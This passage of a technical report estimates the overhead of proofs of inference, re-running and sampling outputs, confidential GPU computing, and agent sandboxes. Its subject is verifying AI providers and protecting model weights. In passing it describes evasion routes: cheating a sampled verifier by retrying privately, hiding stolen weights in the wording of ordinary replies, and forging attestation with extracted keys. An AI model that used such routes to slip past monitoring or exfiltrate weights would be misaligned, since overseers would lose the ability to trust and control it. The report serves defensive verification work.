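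Checking the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 12 rounds of this kind, each of which halves the number of terms in the sum. In a full model, each layer's input is the output of the layer before, so the prover starts at the model's reply and works backwards to the prompt. Each check ends in a claim that the next check tests.

Functions such as softmax need a different method. For exponentials, Qu and colleagues calculate all possible results in advance and put them in a public table. The prover then shows that every pair of input and output it used appears in the table. For division, the prover supplies the answer and shows that it is correct. To prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with remainder 2, it only has to show that 5 × 3 + 2 = 17 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 4. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) handles square roots similarly,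 checking that the square of the claimed root does not exceed the original number and that the square of the next integer does. According to Qu and colleagues, earlier systems needed hundreds or thousands of separate equations for one such operation.

In practice, the prover derives the random numbers itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can't know them before it has fixed its answers. The verifier doesn't have to send them, so the proof is a file that anyone can check later.

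The file can still leak information about the weights unless the prover masks its messages with random values, which makes the proof zero-knowledge. Solberg's system does not mask them. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs and recommends the system only for open models. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and Infobae notes that the time taken to generate a proof might also reveal something about the weights.

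### Why the prover bears the cost

Proving that a matrix product is correct can take fewer operations than calculating it. Calculating the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 69 billion multiplications, while the sumcheck prover does only a few operations on each of the matrices' 34 million entries. The verifier does even less work, because it checks only 12 small polynomials and a few values from the commitment.

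Most of the prover's extra work comes from the rest of the model. The prover has to encode and hash the intermediate results it commits to, and show that each rounding step is correct. Qu and colleagues found that these rounding checks became the bottleneck. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion table lookups, or roughly 37 million and 43 million per token. The verifier opens only a small random selection of the committed data, so its work grows much more slowly. For a 4,096-token text, Solberg's proof takes 92.5 seconds to generate on a GPU and 19 seconds to check on a single CPU core. Any number of people can check the same proof after one party generates it.

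### Measured proofs of inference

Early tests used tiny networks. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) compared six proof systems on simple networks. For one system, the paper reports that proving a pass takes 0.6 seconds and running it takes 0.008 seconds, and it describes the increase as about 1,000-fold. The Italian firm noze points out in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* that these timings give a ratio of 75.

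In 2025, Qu and colleagues proved GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds on a CPU server, with a proof of only 101 KB. According to Solberg, they used the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and a 16-core CPU. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, describe that work as a partial implementation for a single token. Their own system proves every token of a reply, at 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

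These speeds allow a rough estimate of k. At four bytes per weight, the smallest GPT-2 takes up half a gigabyte. A server CPU that reads 100 GB per second from memory could run it once in about 5 milliseconds, so Qu and colleagues' proof takes up to 5,000 times as long as a single plaintext request. DeepProve needs 0.34 seconds per token, or about 70 times as long on the same assumptions. If the CPU processed many tokens together at 10¹² operations per second, the plaintext time would fall to 0.25 milliseconds per token and DeepProve's k would rise to about 1,400. Running the plaintext model on a stronger machine would raise k further.

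Gailly and colleagues reach 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines. If that figure is for GPT-2, it is almost 11 times the speed of the single-machine version, but k falls only if they use fewer than 11 times as many machines. GPT-2 is also very small, and DeepSeek-V3, the open model from 2024, has about 5,400 times as many weights.

Later in 2026, other groups proved inference with much larger models:

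| Work | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.04 | |
| Gailly and colleagues, one machine | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 2.9 and 1.4 | 1–3.7 s |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 | 17–21 s |
| Attestable (company claim) | Gemma 4 31B | 53–77 | 0.2–0.6 s |

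Solberg used one RTX PRO 6000, and the other two large-model results are for one H100. Attestable, a start-up, announced its results in August 2026. noze notes that outsiders could not rerun the company's tests at that point, and could not assess the security of its proof system because the company had not named it.

FlashProve is the largest measured case, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main figures. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Unlike an FHE server, the prover only has to cover those 17 billion. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB.

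Generating the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model in vLLM, a widely used serving program, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. Adding the original run gives k ≈ 73 to 95. This is far below the 3,000 to 10,000 for encrypted prompts, and the model here is much larger. The baseline is prompt processing. Generating a token in plaintext usually takes more GPU time than reading one, so k should be lower for long replies. At $2 per H100-hour, proving a million tokens costs about $5 in GPU time. Solberg reports a similar ratio of 41 to 50, measured against a serving program written for the same integer model. A better-optimised baseline could raise that ratio.

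Progress has been very fast. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama model, according to Infobae, while FlashProve's throughput works out to about nine seconds for that many. (A customer would wait longer, because FlashProve reaches this speed by proving 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes.)

Developers of the most capable closed models generally don't publish the models' sizes, but FlashProve's test model has about 60% as many weights as DeepSeek-V3, so size is probably no longer the main obstacle. Text length may be a bigger one, since FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens and an AI agent can easily process hundreds of thousands. In Solberg's tests, one text of 16,384 tokens took 57% longer to prove than four texts of 4,096 tokens each, because the work in the attention step grows with the square of the length.

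### Proofs about a slightly different model

All these large-model proofs use integer arithmetic, and the integer model does not behave exactly like the one a company would normally serve. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. The loss of quality was modest. On two newer Qwen models, the integer version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

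For FlashProve, Solberg cites figures showing that the ordinary and integer models disagree at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If disagreements are independent, a 100-token reply from the ordinary model has less than a 0.1% chance of matching the integer model throughout. Consistent with this, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary model matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest company that kept its usual software would therefore fail a strict check almost every time. It could instead serve the integer model or use FlashProve's looser check, which accepts some deviations and so gives a dishonest company more room to cheat.

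Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove the ordinary floating-point computation directly. After each reply, the prover commits to the model's intermediate results and proves only a random selection of steps, with a small tolerance for rounding. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong and the prover must prove n random steps, the chance of catching the error is 1 − (1 − σ)ⁿ. With σ = 0.5 and n = 20, a single attempt at cheating has about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

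A dishonest provider could, however, make many attempts in private and publish only one that passes. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, which requires sampling 105 steps from each of three groups, or 315 in all. Even then, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply without breaking the guarantee. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 2,073 steps and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Song reports proving a reply's computation at full sampling strength only for models with up to 0.6 billion weights.

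### Proofs of training

Training is much harder to prove because the proof must cover a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update for each of many steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaizen, a 2024 system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image network. That is the largest proof of a full training step in the sources discussed here. At this rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. A GPU does such a step in a fraction of a second, so k is at least in the thousands.

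Even if the overhead of training proofs fell to FlashProve's factor of 72, proving a run like Grok 4's, whose plaintext computation cost $0.7 billion, would take about $50 billion of extra compute. A narrower claim might be cheaper to prove. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions groups working on proofs of how much computation a training run used.

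Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a test result instead of the training. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't train the model on them. The developer then proves the model's score. The auditor could use this to check how often a model refuses dangerous requests. On texts of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The operations were tested individually, so a complete proof would take longer.

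Such a proof supplies evidence missing from the joint evaluation described under MPC, where a developer could enter a safer model's weights. If the test result and later replies carry the same fingerprint, they came from the same model. The proof does not show what data the developer used or how much compute the run took.

### Re-running outputs

A verifier that has the weights can check the computation by running the model again. Checking a reply is faster than writing it, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together, as it would a prompt.

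Verification is difficult because the same model gives slightly different numbers on different GPUs. *DiFR* (2025) treats verification as a statistical test. The provider declares its weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. The verifier runs the declared model over the prompt and the reply, and calculates how far the reply departs from the model's predictions. It then has to decide whether ordinary rounding explains the differences or the provider changed something, such as the weights or the precision.

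*TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider save a compact record of the model's internal values, which the verifier compares with its own. The record is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a 1,024-token request, compared with almost 19 MB for a FlashProve proof. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers contributed by strangers, used TOPLOC to check their work. It reports that checking is up to 100 times as fast as generating the replies.

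At that speed, re-running every output would add only about 1% to the compute bill. The main constraint is that the checker needs the model's weights. A regulator might get them, but an ordinary customer of a closed model won't, and rival states are unlikely to give each other their best models. Proofs are worth their much higher cost mainly when the checker can't get the weights.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes two protocols that use private inference to verify the computation by adding a few extra tokens. The extra compute is small only if the inference is already private. Private inference with FHE takes thousands of times as much compute as ordinary inference, so if privacy isn't needed, a FlashProve-style proof takes much less.

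Customers can also do part of the computation themselves. In *Maverick* (2026), a system unrelated to the Llama model of the same name, the customer's computer sends the matrix multiplications to a server and checks the results. A laptop can use a 400-billion-weight model this way at 7 to 15 tokens per second.

### The chance of catching a cheat

A verifier that can't check every output can check a random sample. If a provider alters m outputs and the verifier re-runs each output with probability s, the chance of catching at least one altered output is 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. The table shows this chance when the provider alters 1% of its outputs and the verifier re-runs 1%.

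| | 10,000 outputs | 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Altered outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Altered outputs that the verifier re-runs, on average | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of catching at least one | 63% | 99.996% |
| The same, if a re-run exposes only half of all alterations | 39% | 99.3% |

The verifier would need about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance.

These figures assume that the verifier chooses outputs at random, and that the provider has already committed to all its outputs and can't predict the choice. If the provider could leave altered outputs out of the records, sampling would miss them. The third row also assumes that a re-run always exposes an alteration. None of the rows accounts for false alarms, which matter more as the sample grows. If one honest output in 1,000 looked suspicious, a verifier that re-ran 1,000 outputs should expect about one false alarm, so it would need to look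 for a pattern before accusing anyone.

*INTELLECT-2* combines sampling with penalties. If the verifier checks 1% of outputs, a provider that cheats on one gets away with it 99 times out of 100. The penalty therefore has to be more than 99 times what the provider saves by cheating.

Random selection also makes proofs practical for a large service. Suppose a company serves 10 million replies and has to prove 1,000 of them, chosen at random afterwards. If it altered 1% of all replies, about ten of the selected ones would be altered, and the chance of catching at least one would again be above 99.99%. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 proofs of 1,024 tokens each take about 2.6 GPU-hours. If all the replies are about equally long, this adds less than 1% to the company's compute. However, the company would have to serve the integer model, or unaltered replies would fail too.

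Checking a random sample of replies works well against a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but poorly against someone who tampers with a single important reply. Checking 1% of replies would miss that one 99% of the time. Theft of weights may fall somewhere in between. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies inference checks to this threat. A thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies by influencing the choice of words. Stealing a large model this way would take a great many altered replies, so even a small random sample would have a good chance of including one.

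## Protected hardware for inference and training

A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids most of the overhead of encrypted computation and proofs because the processor works on unencrypted data. The remaining overhead comes mainly from encrypting data before they leave the protected chip.

### Following one request

A company that runs its model on a rented server can use a confidential virtual machine to keep the server's owner from reading the weights or the customers' prompts. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, and the server's owner can normally read its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that the owner never has. Intel calls its version TDX and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.

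NVIDIA's GPUs have a matching confidential mode, which works only with a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA has published few details about this mode. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed its design on the H100, largely by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. When the GPU starts, it verifies NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, then blocks the rest of the server from accessing its protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register addresses in this mode. Almost all returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has not documented what those registers do.

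Attestation lets the company check remotely that these protections are on. NVIDIA burns a secret key into every GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives a signing key from this secret and its firmware, and signs a report containing 64 hashes of its firmware and settings. A verification program checks that the signature traces back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates, and that the hashes match approved values. The processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) links the two reports by embedding the GPU's in the processor's.

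The company keeps the weights encrypted until both reports pass, when a key server sends the decryption key. If the owner has tampered with the start-up software, the hashes don't match and the server doesn't send the key. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that attesting a processor and a GPU took 1.16 seconds, excluding network delay because the verifier was on the same server. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds nothing to later requests.

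The standard processor report covers only what the virtual machine loaded at startup. Schambach and colleagues add a module that also hashes the AI application before it receives any keys, which takes another 15 milliseconds. A developer could probably show a regulator in the same way that it had loaded an approved misuse filter along with the model.

Once the model is running, a customer's device can also check the reports and open an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt and must pass it to the GPU over PCIe, a link the owner could tap. At start-up, the GPU and its driver agreed on a shared secret and derived 44 keys from it for different channels. The driver encrypts the prompt with one of these keys and leaves it in a staging buffer in unprotected memory. The GPU copies the encrypted prompt, checks that nobody has altered it,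 and decrypts it into its own memory.

The model runs on plaintext inside the GPU package. Gu and colleagues report that the H100's memory chips, which sit in the same package as the processor, also hold plaintext. Asad and Grunseid describe data in the memory of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs as encrypted, so either the two generations differ or one of the descriptions is wrong. Either way, Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown in the arithmetic itself.

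A model too large for one GPU has to run on several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between chips. On Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption in the multi-GPU mode to improve performance. According to NVIDIA's *580trd1 trusted computing solutions release notes*, this mode works only when eight GPUs and four switches all belong to one virtual machine. Other customers' software therefore can't reach the link, but someone who tapped it physically could read the traffic. Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. NVIDIA's software did not support this on the B200 until a later driver release.

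### The delay on every instruction

A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels. One might multiply two matrices and the next apply a softmax. The CPU submits each kernel to the GPU, and in confidential mode it does so through an encrypted command channel. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission without confidential mode and 15.7 with it. Confidential mode did not lengthen the wait for a kernel to finish.

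Twelve microseconds is a short time, but a language model needs many submissions for every token. Asad and Grunseid used the serving program vLLM to run Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, for eight users at once. Each decoding step, which produces one token for every user, needed about 185 submissions.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decoding step | 4.51 ms | 6.79 ms |
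| Tokens per second, all eight users | 1,772 | 1,179 |

The step takes 2.28 milliseconds longer, which is almost exactly 185 times the extra delay per submission. That makes k = 1.5, even though encryption used only 0.5% of the processor's time. When more users share a step, the step gets longer but the added delay stays the same, so Asad and Grunseid expect the overhead to fall towards 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service.

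Developers can avoid most of the delay by recording the whole series of kernels as a "CUDA graph", which the processor submits once. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a simplified imitation of a language model that uses 181 kernels per step. Protection lengthened the step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds (k = 2.41) with separate submissions, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds (k = 1.04) with a single graph. The vLLM test also used graphs, but vLLM splits them at every attention layer, so it still had many submissions.

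The 12-microsecond figure is a minimum. It accounts for only 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that protection added to the separate submissions in the stripped-down test. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per submission with all eight of the server's GPUs in confidential mode.

Standard software also loses time when it reads results back from the GPU. After each step, the processor copies the chosen tokens out of the GPU, and a good serving program does this while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the staging buffer and the program has to wait for it, so the GPU sits idle. In SGLang, another serving program, this reduced the throughput of an 8-billion-weight model by 34 to 39% (k = 1.52 to 1.64). A patch that gives the copying to a separate worker cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, the same as without protection.

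Idle GPUs use less electricity. At the highest load in this SGLang test, power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts with protection on. An operator that owns its GPUs recovers a small part of the overhead through lower electricity bills, but one that rents them by the hour saves nothing.

### Inference on several GPUs

Models spread over several GPUs usually use tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a slice of every matrix. The GPUs then have to add up their partial results in every layer, an operation called an all-reduce. All of this traffic goes over NVLink, where Blackwell encrypts it. Better software can reduce the number of submissions, but it can't remove this encryption.

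The overhead is still small if the model writes long replies. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, on prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of 2,048. Protection reduced throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. The four GPUs had 94% of the throughput of the eight, so switching to four would cut GPU time per token by almost half, far more than encryption adds.

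The overhead is larger for short replies. The all-reduces during prompt processing carry a lot of data and delay the computation, while those during token generation carry little and can overlap with the GPU's memory accesses. With the same prompts and replies of 256 tokens, output on eight GPUs fell by 14.4%.

This difference matters for safety uses that do nearly all of their work on the prompt, such as a monitor that reads a long conversation and answers "safe" or "unsafe", or a multiple-choice test. A developer that protects such systems should probably budget for an overhead above 10% if it splits the model by tensor parallelism, and closer to 2% if it can avoid that. With no tensor parallelism in the attention step, a 397-billion-weight model writing 256 tokens per prompt lost 1.9% of its throughput on 32,000-token prompts but 11.1% on 4,000-token prompts.

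Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that develops confidential-computing software and benefits if customers believe the overhead is low. Their method is careful, as described earlier, and they publish unfavourable results alongside the headline figure of 1 to 3% overhead. But they chose the configurations and wrote some of the patches, so the figure would be more convincing if an outside group reproduced it.

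NVIDIA has the same interest and reports slightly worse figures. It advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but its table for the B300, a later Blackwell chip, shows output falling by 1.0% to 7.5%. Output fell by 2% or less in only two of the 14 settings. The average loss was about 5% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 3% for prompts of 8,192.

### Why the studies disagree

Overhead in studies of Hopper GPUs ranges from almost none to more than 60%. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports less than 7% for most typical requests. In a 2026 test of an H100, Wang and colleagues at Mozilla and its subsidiary Anonym found latency 21 to 30% higher.

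Part of the disagreement arises because the groups emphasise different measurements. The 7% in Zhu and colleagues' paper is for generation speed. They also found that the first token took 18 to 19% longer to arrive for the two smaller models on an H100, close to the 21.8% that Wang and colleagues measured for Mistral-7B.

The latency figures from Wang and colleagues also come from a heavily overloaded server. They sent ten requests per second to Mistral-7B, but in their other test the same type of GPU could complete only about 1.5 per second. As a result, requests waited an average of 280 seconds for the first token without protection and 341 seconds with it, almost all of it in a queue. Throughput is a better measure here. Across both tests, the unprotected machine produced between 11.5% and 21.1% more than the protected one, so k was between 1.12 and 1.21.

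That is still well above the result for tuned Blackwell software. Wang and colleagues did no low-level profiling, so their data cannot show where the time went. Their service may have had the problems with submissions and copying that Asad and Grunseid found in standard software. The older hardware may also have contributed.

Zhu and colleagues' results fit the idea of a fixed delay per token. For a single request to Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, protection raised the time per token from 7.6 to 8.1 milliseconds. At the B200's rate, that extra half millisecond would be about 45 submissions. They found no measurable overhead for Llama-3.1-70B and concluded that large models run almost as fast with protection as without. But their 70B model ran extremely slowly, at 403 milliseconds per token, so an extra half millisecond would have been too small to detect. An H100 can read that model's compressed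 weights from memory in about 9 milliseconds. If the software ran near that speed, the same delay would add as much as 6% to the time per token.

Confidential mode tends to slow a system by a larger factor if the system is faster in plaintext, unless its developers have also adapted it to confidential mode. Schambach and colleagues ran NVIDIA's highly optimised TensorRT-LLM software on an H200, with short prompts and replies of 128 tokens each. Protection increased the time between tokens by 35 to 74%, with the smallest increases at large batch sizes.

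The table converts the main results to overhead factors. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares two rented machines, one with protection and one without.

| Work | GPU | Model | Software | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | vLLM, 2024 version | 1.03 in batches, 1.07 for single requests |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Llama-2-7B | vLLM, 2025 version | under about 1.1 |
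| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | no tuning reported | 1.12–1.21 |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | TensorRT-LLM | 1.35–1.74 |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen3-8B | standard SGLang | 1.52–1.64 |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | patched SGLang | about 1.01, at worst 1.07 |
| Asad and Grunseid | four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | patched SGLang, long replies | 1.02–1.03 |
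| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | patched SGLang | 1.01–1.08 |

The two single-B200 rows use models of very different sizes, so the patches do not account for all of the difference between the rows. A large developer with its own engineers can reasonably plan for k of about 1.03 to 1.05 on Blackwell for ordinary replies. A small team that uses whatever software is available should allow for 1.2 to 1.6.

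These figures also apply to safety uses, because a developer protecting its weights from theft would run the same software on the same chips. A test that starts a new protected machine for every task also has to repeat the attestation and reload the weights each time. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to a protected GPU at 3.5 GB per second in one test and about 10 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. At those speeds, a 16 GB model with 8 billion weights would take 1.6 to 4.6 seconds to load instead of 0.3. The delay is negligible in an hour-long test but significant in a ten-second one.

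### Training on one machine

Training requires much more communication between GPUs than inference does. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s:

| Model | Step without protection | Step with protection | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 1.13 |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 1.24 |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 1.11 |

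They attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Encryption slowed an all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB per second, a drop of 16%, although their table gives 10%. Lower bandwidth alone would make even a step consisting entirely of communication take only about 1.2 times as long. The 8-bit run slowed by more than that, so some other delay must contribute. It may come from small messages, which took 14.5 microseconds with encryption and 3.7 without. The practical figure is 10 to 13%, because the 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit version even without protection, and a developer with this setup would have no reason to use it.

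In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that hardware protection made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights.

Lee and colleagues used data parallelism, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and trains it on different examples. After each step, the GPUs average their gradients, the corrections they have calculated for the weights, by passing pieces of them around a ring. Each piece must be encrypted and authenticated when it leaves one GPU, then decrypted and checked when it reaches the next. With four GPUs, Lee and colleagues count 12 of these security operations per exchange. GPT-2 XL needs 142 exchanges per training step, or 1,704 operations.

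Lee and colleagues reduced the slowdown by combining the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges. When they raised the size of an exchange from 44 MB to about 430 MB, the slowdown for GPT-2 XL fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. On two GPUs, it was 1.62 times.

The remaining gap between k = 3 and k = 1.13 comes largely from how the encryption was done. NVIDIA had not released drivers for encrypted multi-GPU training, so Lee and colleagues wrote encryption programs that ran on the GPUs' general-purpose cores. They checked these programs against NVIDIA's real confidential mode, but only on a single GPU, so the check did not cover traffic between GPUs. Their setup matches neither of NVIDIA's products, because the H100's multi-GPU mode does not encrypt NVLink and Blackwell encrypts it with dedicated circuits.

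The workload made the ratio worse because GPT-2 XL took up so much memory that each GPU could process only one example at a time. Gradient size depends on the size of the model, not the number of examples, so the GPUs did very little computation for each large exchange of gradients. ResNet-50, a small image network, processed 1,024 examples at a time and was only 3.3 times slower on four GPUs, even before tuning.

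The measured 10 to 13% is therefore a much better guide than the 2025 figures for a developer training on a single Blackwell machine. Lee and colleagues' result is still a warning that default training settings, which favour many small exchanges, may work badly in confidential mode.

### Training across many machines

Neither study measured training on more than one machine. A frontier model trains on tens of thousands of GPUs or more, in thousands of machines, and the GPUs have to synchronise their gradients across the whole cluster. NVLink carries only part of that traffic, and the rest goes over an ordinary data-centre network.

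The overhead on that network is likely to be higher. In an unprotected cluster, a network card reads data directly from the GPU's memory, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead go from the GPU to its processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the other GPU. Only one processor core handles encryption between a GPU and its processor, which limits that connection to about 10 GB per second, and adding cores doesn't help. Lee and colleagues also expect encryption on the processors to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, but they base this on NVIDIA's documentation and did not test it.

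In a hypothetical example, each GPU has to send 20 GB per training step. A 400 Gbit/s (50 GB/s) network card takes 0.4 seconds to send this data. The encrypted route through the processor takes at least 2 seconds, so each transfer takes at least 1.6 seconds longer.

| Training step | Plaintext time | Time with protection | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long step, transfer fully hidden behind computation | 10 s | 10 s | 1.00 |
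| Long step, GPUs wait for the transfer | 10 s | 11.6 s | 1.16 |
| Short step, GPUs wait for the transfer | 2 s | 3.6 s | 1.80 |

The developer could move down the table by adding machines, because each GPU would then do less computation per step but send about as much gradient data. Frontier developers already design their training runs to overlap communication with computation, and they might be able to hide much of the extra time in the same way. Any overhead factor for a whole frontier run is a guess until someone measures it.

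The uncertainty about overhead amounts to more than $1 billion for a run like Grok 4's, which would cost about $0.7 billion in plaintext at the prices used earlier. An overhead of 13% would add roughly $90 million, while an overhead factor of 3, as in Lee and colleagues' tuned test, would add $1.4 billion.

Newer hardware may solve part of the problem. A standard called TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine take direct, encrypted control of a GPU or network card, which would remove the detour through the staging buffer. Asad and Grunseid say their system did not yet support it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims near-native performance for Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, but gives no measurements. Even if the claim is accurate, a frontier run would need many hundreds of these racks, and the network between them would still affect performance.

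A developer could also protect its weights during training by securing the building, the network and the staff accounts instead of using confidential mode. This would keep k close to 1 but would give outsiders no attestation of what the cluster was doing.

### What the hardware cannot guarantee

NVIDIA issues the GPU's identity, signs the firmware and publishes the list of approved hashes. If it signed malicious firmware, voluntarily or under pressure from a government, the attestation reports would still pass. Outsiders also can't inspect most of the firmware or the main CUDA software, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code. A company that already buys NVIDIA's chips may accept this dependence on NVIDIA. The dependence is a much bigger obstacle for a treaty, because a rival state would have to trust an American manufacturer.

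Gu and colleagues found several smaller weaknesses in the H100's design. The contents of commands between the processor and the GPU are encrypted, but much of the information sent with them is readable, including each command's position in the queue. An owner could learn something about what the GPU was doing by watching this information, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing it. Large transfers also take measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. Gu and colleagues reported these problems to NVIDIA. Encrypting the remaining information or making every transfer take the same time would probably raise the overhead a little.

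Confidential mode does not protect against people with legitimate access to the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common program for managing cloud software, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. Their system prevents this by giving the keys only to the attested application. This matters a great deal for weight security because the thief might be an employee.

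Researchers have also broken the protection physically. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, lists three such attacks published in 2025 and 2026, all targeting the processor's memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that one of them extracted a key that underlies Intel's attestation. Anyone with such a key could forge a valid attestation report for an unprotected machine, and a key server that accepted the report would send that machine the weights. The paper's own attack needs only software and extracts a similar root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors.

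Manufacturers usually exclude the more sophisticated physical attacks from their security guarantees, and researchers who build on the hardware often do the same. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of generative models, assumes that the H100 is trustworthy and excludes attacks on the memory connections.

The risk from physical attacks depends on who has the machine. A remote hacker can't attach a device to a server's memory, so confidential mode still makes it considerably harder for them to steal weights. A cloud company's technician could attach one, although cameras and locked racks would make it risky. In treaty verification, the state under inspection owns the building and has years to work on the chips, so attestation alone would be weak evidence. Inspectors would probably also need tamper-evident enclosures and regular visits, which are fixed costs.

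## Sandboxes for AI agents

Unlike encryption and protected hardware, a sandbox is meant to limit the AI's own actions, but the model itself rarely runs inside it. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk by an engineer on OpenAI's agent infrastructure, describes the loop in which an agent works. The model writes a reply that may include a command, such as one to run a program's tests. Software called the harness picks out the command, runs it in the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which writes its next reply.

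The model runs on GPUs outside the sandbox, so running it takes the same amount of compute with or without the sandbox. The extra compute is used on the ordinary CPUs that run the agent's commands. This kind of sandbox limits what those commands can reach, but it doesn't filter what the model tells a user.

### From a container to a disconnected machine

A Linux program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. Its requests to the kernel are called system calls. The main isolation methods differ in which kernel handles these calls and what else the sandbox shares with its host.

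| Method | Shared with the host | Where time or memory goes |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | Loading the software; very little after that |
| gVisor, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The hardware, and the host's kernel through a narrow interface | System calls, file reads, memory management |
| Small virtual machine (microVM), such as Firecracker | The hardware and a few simulated devices | Starting a kernel, reserved memory, switching between guest and host |
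| Separate machine | Usually a network | Slow start-up, idle hardware |
| Disconnected network | Only what people carry across | Staff time, missing tools and information |

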